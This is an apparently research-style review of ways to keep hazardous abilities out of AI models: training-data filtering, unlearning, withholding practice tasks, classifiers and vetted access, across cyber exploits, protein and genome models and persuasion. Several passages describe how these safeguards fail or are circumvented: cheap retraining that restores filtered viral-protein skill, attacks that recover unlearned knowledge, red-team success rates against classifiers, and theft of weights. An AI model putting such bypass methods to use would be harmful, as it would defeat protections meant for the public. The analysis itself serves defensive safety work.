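An attacker can look up known flaws in public databases, read how others exploited them, and study how a particular program works internally. *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposed filtering out most of this information. It listed the source code of common targets, such as Linux's networking code, as more debatable.

*RedSage* (2026) describes a language model for security work whose developers gathered 11.8 billion tokens of security text, partly by filtering the web and partly by hand. That is about 0.2% as much text as was used to train Olmo 3. So developers can evidently find security text in bulk, as premise 1 requires, but it isn't confined to a few documents.

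*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real experiment on removing cybersecurity text from training data. It gives the full account of GRAM, the method that gives each sensitive subject its own removable group of neurons, and compares it with ordinary filtered models. Every model had about 800 million weights and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, scientific papers and ordinary code. The unfiltered model was also trained on about 40 million tokens on each of four specialised subjects, while each filtered model was trained on at most one of the four. One of these subjects was cybersecurity, covered by research papers on security, networking and operating systems.

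To measure the damage, they found the point in the unfiltered model's training when it predicted a kind of text as well as the filtered model did at the end. On the general text, that point averaged 99% of the way through training, so the filtered models had lost almost nothing. The average covers web text and papers as well as code, so it could hide a small loss in programming.

This was an easy test of premise 2, because the security papers made up only 0.25% of the training text and attackers probably learn more from code and informal write-ups, which stayed in.

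Programmers discuss security in ordinary bug reports and code comments, so any realistic filter would miss some of these discussions. Roland and colleagues also tried training with labels on only half the data. The filtered models then did as well on the subjects they weren't meant to learn as the unfiltered model had 85% of the way through its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%.

### Unlearning it afterwards

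Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, so more teams have tried it on security knowledge. They mostly use the cyber part of WMDP, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions according to *ICCU* (2026).

Whether a model keeps ordinary computing knowledge seems to depend on the method. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large drop on offensive security questions, with minimal effect on general computing questions. In *AGT^AO* (2026), one method lowered a model's score on college computer science to 15, well below the 25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. The paper's own method left the score at 51, about where it started.

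*UNBIND* (2026) suppressed particular pieces of code that two models had learned to reproduce, then tested the models on programming itself rather than on questions about computing. The models reproduced almost none of the suppressed code, and solved at most two fewer problems on one programming test and at most six fewer on another. But the code wasn't chosen for being dangerous, and a developer who wanted to suppress an exploit technique would have to suppress every way of writing it.

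So there is some evidence that security facts can be removed without much harm to programming, but it is less clear that they stay removed. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning was notably fragile on the cyber questions. An attack raised the model's accuracy on 21 of the 28 questions examined. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21, compared with 14% of the other seven. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from better guessing, the same problem that O'Brien and colleagues found in the biology questions.

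An average score can also make a model look safer than it is. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) broke hacking knowledge down into separate concepts and found that some survived unlearning even when overall accuracy fell. Those concepts could be enough for an attacker, who needs only one technique that works.

### Why missing facts may matter less in software

Premise 3 would be doubtful even with a perfect filter, because the facts about a flaw are in the program itself. An attacker usually has a copy of the software, and often its source code, which they can put in the prompt. A model that reads code well can then work out how the program behaves. Repairs to open-source software also reveal where the flaws were.

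The training cutoff already acts as a partial version of this filter, since no model has read about flaws discovered after its training data was collected. Models such as Opus 5 have still found flaws without any clues.

General techniques for getting past a program's defences are a better candidate for filtering, because they aren't in the code under attack and Opus 5 lagged mainly at completing exploits. But Mythos Preview used an unpublished technique, which suggests that the strongest models may not need some of the literature.

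In OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, browsing the web rarely helped the model with hacking. Perhaps the model lacked something other than facts, or perhaps it had already learned the useful ones in pretraining. Testing a version trained without security text on exploit development would show which explanation is right. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, so filtering might slow hacking more than this argument suggests.

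### What protein and genome models leave out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a genome is a string of DNA letters. Researchers can train a language model on these sequences by having it predict missing or upcoming letters. The model learns what *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) calls "statistical dependencies", roughly which letters tend to occur together. This is useful in medicine, for example to predict which mutations will stop a protein from working, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

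Developers usually release these models with open weights, so their main safeguard is to leave data out of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, reviews the main examples. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model that covers all domains of life, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes this exclusion as deliberate. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins.

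Black and colleagues (2025) then trained Evo 2 further on viral genomes that its developers had excluded, which improved some of its dual-use abilities. This shows that further training can weaken the effect of the exclusion. But it is unclear how much of the missing ability came back because, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

### Six levels of filter, five sizes of model

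To make that comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, using the design of an established protein model called ESM-2. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The researchers defined six nested sets of proteins:

- **Tier 0:** all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms
- **Tier 1:** all viral proteins
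- **Tier 2:** proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- **Tier 3:** proteins from viruses that infect humans
- **Tier 4:** proteins from viruses of particular concern
- **Tier 5:** proteins from influenza A

They trained models without the proteins in each of tiers 0 to 3, but did not train models of the largest size with the two narrower filters. They used the last two tiers only for testing. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of database entries and the narrowest 0.11%.

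Finding the data to remove was much easier than it is with text, because public databases record which organism a sequence comes from. The results also supported premise 2, since filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences but left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

The effect of filtering grew with model size, as in the language-model experiments. Maiwald and colleagues had each model rank a set of mutations by how harmful they would be, then compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, where a score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, about 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement from larger size.

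However, the filter had much less effect on most kinds of virus than these averages suggest. In the largest model, about 78% of the drop in performance at predicting viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. ESM-2 models are fairly poor at viruses in general, so a more capable design could lose more performance to filtering.

### How cheaply the ability came back

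The researchers then trained the filtered models on the excluded sequences and measured the computing this took in exaFLOPs (units of $10^{18}$ calculations). The table shows the computing needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions for the viral proteins that took longest to recover at the middle model size, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. The last column compares this amount with the computing for the original training, using the usual rule of thumb that training takes about six calculations per weight per token.

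| Weights in the model | Computing needed to recover | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.25–0.42% |

For the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues put the price at between $47 and $79. Predictions about mutations and predictions for proteins from viruses that infect humans both took less computing to restore. The extra training made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones.

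The researchers suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but the trend is hard to judge from three model sizes. The cost rose about twelvefold from 150 million to 650 million weights, a roughly fourfold increase in size, and then rose roughly in proportion to size up to 3 billion. If it stayed proportional, restoring a model a hundred times larger would still cost less than $10,000.

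They also trained only one model of each kind for less time than the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped training, so a fully trained model might lose more capability and take longer to restore. None of the tests measured how much the models would help someone cause harm.

For text, O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. But most of the relevant protein data is already in public databases, and anyone can use the labels that help a developer exclude a virus to find it.

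### A knowledge-bound hazard without facts

The lost abilities are knowledge-bound by the removal test, because removing a small, identifiable part of the data lowered the models' performance on viral proteins. No single sequence contains a description of how a virus behaves, so the test can apply to a pattern spread over many examples as well as to a fact in a document.

The models were also poor at inferring what was missing. When the filter removed only some viral families, the 650-million-weight model did worse mainly on those families, and its knowledge of the others helped little. This supports premise 3 more strongly than any of the experiments on text do. Some inference was possible, though. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered 3-billion-weight model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed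 63% of the original gap, but an unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed well ahead.

Premise 3 fails here mostly because a person can put the data back. Changing reinforcement learning would help little, since these models get most of their ability from pretraining. The researchers suggest controlling access to the models or to the sequence data. Their results give some reason to think controlling the data would work, because a model seems to need data from a viral family to perform well on that family. But this would only protect data that isn't already public.

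### What makes a model persuasive

Companies, political campaigns and charities could use a persuasive model honestly, but fraudsters and propagandists could use the same model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect of a conversation is the difference in average opinion between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

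| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | +1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Personalising the arguments | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to later training. The reward-model result doesn't quite show that persuasion is a skill that improves with practice, even though the GPT-4o difference looks like good evidence of that.

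The reward model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model's weights never changed, so it could already write the better replies, and the reward model elicited that ability, much as repeated attempts do in programming. This raised the opinion shift produced by a model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as the older GPT-4o produced. Leaving persuasion out of reinforcement learning wouldn't have prevented this increase.

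The most persuasive approaches also tended to produce more factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since a prompt that asks for evidence may change a reply in other ways too.

### Outperforming people who persuade for a living

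*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
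|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters improved only slightly, if at all, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

The AI normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from a rhetorical technique that people lack.

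The AI was also better at raising money. People who had talked to it gave Save the Children 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity, gave 6.6 pence more. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

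All of these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. Few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, so the practical effect may depend more on how many people a campaign can reach than on how persuasive each conversation is.

### What either lever could exclude

There is almost no text that a developer could usefully filter out to make a model less persuasive. The claims a model uses to persuade people concern subjects such as health, housing and immigration, and a model that knew nothing about them would be useless to most people. Removing books and papers on persuasion may not help much either, because in the 2025 experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found that two techniques from that literature, moral reframing and deep canvassing, worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

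Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. A model that lacked the facts could presumably make up claims and still be convincing. Premise 1 fails completely for persuasion, because the ability isn't contained in any particular documents.

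Premise 5 fails as well. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but nothing suggests that OpenAI trained it to persuade. Most customers want a model that quickly gives long, well-organised answers full of relevant information, and such answers also changed people's minds. Task selection could still exclude training aimed specifically at persuasion, but a campaign would keep most of the extra effect.

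Reward design could change how a model persuades. In the 2025 experiments, choosing replies with the reward model made the open models' claims slightly less accurate, while training them on successful conversations made the claims more accurate without a significant change in persuasion. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A developer could therefore reward accuracy and probably get a model that misleads people less but persuades them about as well, though it would still be able to mislead them.

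Persuasion therefore fits neither class. Removing any small set of documents would probably make little difference, and there is only weak evidence that targeted practice adds much. The ability comes with general competence at conversation. In these experiments, only limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies took away its lead. Even then, the AI was as persuasive as a coached debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once. A company can impose such limits on its own service but not on a model that other people run.

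## Choosing a lever for a given hazard

Few hazards are purely knowledge-bound or purely skill-bound, so a developer choosing between filtering and restricting practice will find it more useful to ask six narrower questions, most of which experiments can answer.

### Six questions

1. *How few documents carry the information?* The developer can remove the most relevant documents in steps, and record how much of the corpus has to go before a model's score falls to chance.
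2. *Can the model find or infer the information while it works?* A filtered model can attempt the same task with no tools, with a search engine, and with the right document already in its prompt. If search closes most of the gap between the first and last of these, the filter does little for a model that can search.
3. *Can a program check whether an attempt succeeded?* The thing to measure is the time and money it takes to mark one attempt without an expert. If marking is cheap, anyone can set up practice, or just keep trying until something works.
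4. *How far does the hazardous practice overlap with useful work?* This takes three versions of a model: one before practice, one that has practised only useful tasks, and one that has practised hazardous tasks as well.
5. *Who holds the weights?*
6. *What does it cost to reverse a mistake?*

For the fourth question, let $P_0$, $P_u$ and $P_{u+h}$ be the success rates of the three versions on the hazardous task. The overlap is the share of the improvement that useful practice produces on its own:

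$$O = \frac{P_u - P_0}{P_{u+h} - P_0}$$

If the three rates are 10%, 40% and 50%, then $O = 0.75$, and leaving out the hazardous tasks prevents only a quarter of the improvement.

The fifth question has more than two answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) lists several levels of access, including services that let customers fine-tune a model they can't download. A customer could try to teach the model what a filter removed, but the company running the service can inspect the customer's training data first.

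Mistakes are much easier to reverse at some stages than at others. Classifiers are the easiest to correct. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and by 11 June had changed how one of its new safeguards behaved. Choosing the wrong reinforcement learning tasks is harder to correct, but the developer can go back to a version of the model saved before that stage and repeat the stage.

Tightening a pretraining filter is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model from the start. Loosening it is easier. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford estimate that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. The developer's advantage is presumably a bigger budget and a copy of the removed text, so it wouldn't hold against a well-funded attacker with good data.

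Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but other people will have kept copies. Releasing the model to progressively larger groups first gives the developer a chance to notice and address a mistake before publishing the weights.

### Five hazards compared

In this table, (J) marks a judgement that no published experiment tests directly. The other entries rest on the experiments described in earlier sections.

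| Hazard | Do few documents carry it? | Found or inferred in use? | Can a program check success? | Overlap with useful practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen information | A small share, easy to find | Found by search; inference unclear | No (J) | Low, because it needs little practice (J) |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | No, widely scattered (J) | Partly (J) | Yes for computer tasks, slowly for physical ones | High (J) |
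| Exploit development | No (J) | Mostly, from the program itself (J) | Yes, often in seconds | High for finding flaws, lower for completing exploits (J) |
| Biological design models | Yes, and public databases label the data | Inferred poorly, but users can train it back in | Yes for predictions, no for living organisms (J) | Little practice to restrict |
| Persuasion | No (J) | Yes, and false claims work too | Roughly, with a reward model | Almost total (J) |

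The entry for inferring pathogen information is the least certain. Experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely proposed anything they considered new. This suggests that even a very strong model can't easily make a discovery that is missing from its training text. But Mythos 5 was presumably trained on much of the relevant literature, and rediscovering something that was filtered out may be easier than discovering something nobody knows yet.

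The next table gives the choices these answers suggest. All of them are judgements.

| Hazard | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen information | Classifiers and vetted access, with a filter in case someone steals the weights | Filter both pretraining and midtraining |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Classifiers that recognise dangerous subjects | Filter biology broadly, or don't publish a model that is good enough to matter |
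| Exploit development | Classifiers, and leave out exploit tasks | Leave out exploit tasks, then test how fast retraining restores the skill |
| Biological design models | Vetted access to the full model | Filter, and keep unpublished data private |
| Persuasion | Limit the length and speed of replies, and watch for organised campaigns | Neither lever does much |

For a closed service, the choice depends little on whether the hazard consists of facts or skill, because controls on use come first in every row. The distinction matters more once other people have the weights.

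### Filtering first

The case for filtering first is strongest for open-weight models, where classifiers don't apply and refusals are easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering much harder to undo than the alternatives. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is an awkward tool for dual-use information, where the concern is what the model does for its users rather than what it knows. They still consider it the safer option as long as later stages lack robust safeguards.

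The computing needed to attack a filter is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried costs about \$50. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which would probably cost far more than the computing. The protection therefore comes mainly from the scarcity of good data, which is reasonable to rely on for obscure laboratory details but not for viral protein sequences that anyone can download.

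Developers may be able to do better than plain filtering. Glarou and Jaggi tested a method that pushes a model away from the filtered subject during pretraining. They found that larger models gave a better trade-off between resistance to retraining and lost performance on the text they wanted the model to keep, but their largest model had only about a billion weights.

Another objection is that one developer's filter achieves little if people can already download a comparable unfiltered model. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what already exists. By this measure, a filter on the second-best open model might be worth almost nothing. But by the same reasoning, every developer after the first could skip filtering, and Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

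### Restricting practice

Restricting practice makes most sense for a skill whose tasks a developer can identify and do without. The developer has far less material to check than with pretraining text, and can try again without repeating pretraining. Leaving out cyber tasks also seems to have done Claude Opus 5 little harm.

Reinforcement learning on a task requires a way to score attempts. If a program can do the scoring with little compute, outsiders can use one too and give the model the practice its developer withheld. Withholding practice should therefore work longest when scoring depends on something outsiders can't easily get, such as a private laboratory's records or the opinions of thousands of paid participants. Exploit development is close to the worst case, because a program can easily check whether an exploit works.

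An outsider also needs enough computing power and expertise to run reinforcement learning on a large model. That probably rules out most individuals, but not a government or a rival company.

### Classifiers and vetted access

The alternative is to leave the ability in the model and control who can use it. A model gets filtered facts back through search and withheld skills back through ordinary programming practice. A classifier checks the request and the answer, so the source of the ability doesn't matter.

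The clearest example is Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners, at first those in Project Glasswing, who defend critical software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that respond to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model or develop competing ones.

Cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. Both results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request then goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Developers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal unless they have asked for this fallback.

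The choice of fallback matters because Opus 4.8 is one of the models for which Anthropic left out cyber tasks, and it is far worse than Mythos 5 at completing exploits. The arrangement therefore relies on the fallback model's weaker exploit skills as well as on classifiers, and that model determines how much help an ordinary user can get.

The classifiers were hard but not impossible to beat. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to steer its models into completing a set of hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. Members of the public made about 100,000 attempts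 against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They succeeded on two tasks, and nobody found a method that worked on everything, although participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface.

This approach also keeps the benefits for people who qualify. In one exercise, pairs made up of a biologist and a specialist in language models used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with an expert in plant disease. The sample was only six pairs, but a filter broad enough to hinder an attacker might well have removed some of the help the model gave these pairs.

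The arrangement causes false alarms for ordinary users. Anthropic says it put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. Theft is a more serious weakness. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority.

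Some developers build the control into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the company's flagship model to refuse more when a system has flagged the user as high risk. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, which the developer's software writes at the start of the reply and a user can't supply. One model could then serve both vetted and ordinary users. This method would be useless for a model with open weights, since anyone running the model can write the marker.

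### Combining them

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues recommend layering safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. For example, if someone steals the model's weights, classifiers no longer prevent misuse, but excluding hazardous text from training may still help.

Let $t$ be the chance that an attacker gets the weights, and $b$ the chance that an attacker without them gets past the classifiers. Let $e_s$ be the chance that the model on the company's service has the dangerous ability, and $e_w$ the chance that someone with the weights can use or restore it. The attacker's overall chance is

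$$P = t\,e_w + (1-t)\,b\,e_s$$

The values below are invented.

| Case | $t$ | $b$ | $e_s$ | $e_w$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 6.9% |
| Classifiers and a leaky exclusion | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1% |
| Better classifiers only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 3.0% |
| Open weights, leaky exclusion | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80% |

Here the company gains more from better classifiers than from adding a leaky exclusion. But once it has the better classifiers, two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from theft, which improving them further can't reduce. For open weights only $e_w$ counts, so a developer should judge an exclusion by how well it survives retraining rather than by the model's score on release.

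Combining all the measures has drawbacks. Each exclusion makes the model less useful to legitimate users, and a company that has put its effort into a filter may feel less need to protect the model's weights.

### What companies disclose

The largest developers control access. The analyst firm Futurum Group says in its review, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, advanced cybersecurity work with that model would go first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

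OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra are vague about what was excluded from its training data. The system card mentions filtering the data, "including to reduce personal information". *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Neither description identifies a hazard. OpenAI also reports improving Astra's alignment through the make-up of its pretraining data and its grading in reinforcement learning. This shows that it used both levers to change what the model tends to do, but not that it used them to keep a dangerous ability out.

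OpenAI was more specific about the biosecurity text it filtered out for gpt-oss. This difference makes sense because filtering matters most for open weights, but a company may also have commercial reasons to say less about its best model.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists pornographic, violent and illegal sexual material as examples of what the company filters. This material is closer to the toxic text that filtering handles poorly than to weapons knowledge. Google's filtering may have changed since then, because it has released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

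The evidence on Meta is older and indirect. Maiwald and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper as an example of filtering in a widely used model. The paper is a poor guide to what Meta does now, and a developer that filters its training text doesn't necessarily remove dangerous knowledge.

Of the four companies, only Anthropic seems to have named a kind of task it left out of training. Outsiders can't check that claim or most of the others. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in 2025 that the big companies could filter their data if they wanted to, "and who knows if they do it".

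### Other places to draw the line

Bengio and colleagues have twice summarised when filtering works, but neither summary distinguishes facts from skill. In the 2026 report, they write that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. In the November 2025 update, they suggest that it may be more effective against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

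All three distinctions fit the main results, because researchers have mostly compared sensitive biology with toxic text. Biology is a broad, factual field, and misusing it is complicated. Writing an insult differs in all three respects, so nobody can tell from these comparisons which difference made filtering work.

Exploit development would help test whether filtering works because a hazard is broad and complex or because it depends on knowledge rather than skill. Exploit development is complex, and computer security is a fairly broad field, so both official summaries suggest that filtering would work. If hacking is mainly a skill, however, filtering should work poorly. A single obscure fact about a pathogen would be a useful test of the opposite case, since it is knowledge but is neither broad nor complex.

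Complexity might matter because, in the earlier formula, the chance of success on a task that needs $m$ separate facts is proportional to $a^m$. A filter that leaves the model with a 50% chance of knowing each fact halves the success rate on a task that needs one fact, but divides it by 32 on a task that needs five. Breadth might matter because a broad filter leaves the model less to infer from. On this view, the official summaries are compatible with the distinction between facts and skill, and they help a developer who has already decided to filter judge how broad the filter should be and how much to expect from it.

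### An experiment that would compare the levers

Researchers have studied filtering and practice almost entirely in separate experiments, with different models and tests. A better experiment would vary both. Researchers would pretrain one model on the full text and an otherwise identical one on filtered text, then train two copies of each with reinforcement learning, one with the hazardous tasks and one without them.

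The percentages in this table come from the invented task with five facts and ten steps, so they illustrate what the results might look like.

| | Hazardous tasks included | Hazardous tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 27% | 2.2% |
| Filtered text | 1.1% | 0.09% |

Filtering divides the success rate by about 25 in both columns, because the example assumes that the levers act independently. In percentage points, the effect looks much larger when the model has practised, because success falls by 26 points in the first column and only 2 in the second. Researchers should therefore compare ratios. If practice multiplied success by much less in the filtered model than in the unfiltered one, that would be evidence that missing facts can stop a model from learning the skill.

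The comparison is fair only if the models are otherwise the same. The researchers would have to replace the filtered documents with harmless text from nearby subjects, and the omitted tasks with others of similar length and difficulty. They would also need several runs of each kind, since Qu found that reinforcement learning could succeed with one model and fail with two others trained the same way.

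Each of the four models would attempt the task without tools, with a search engine, and with the right documents in its prompt. The researchers would then train separate copies of each model further on the removed text, the omitted tasks, or both, and record how success rises with the amount spent. That amount should include the cost of collecting the text and building the tasks, which may well exceed the cost of computing.

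A first attempt would work best with a harmless stand-in for the hazard, such as an invented programming language. Its manual contains the facts, using it well takes practice, and a program can mark the answers. The researchers would also know exactly which documents mention it. They could vary how much the task depends on the manual and see whether the better lever changes as the proposal predicts. They could also train some models to practise the stand-in tasks while penalising them for completing those tasks, to see whether the penalty removes the skill or only hides it.

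Pretraining would be the main expense. Researchers could reduce it by starting from the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. They could use harmless biology tasks, but would probably have to begin with easier ones because those models are weak.
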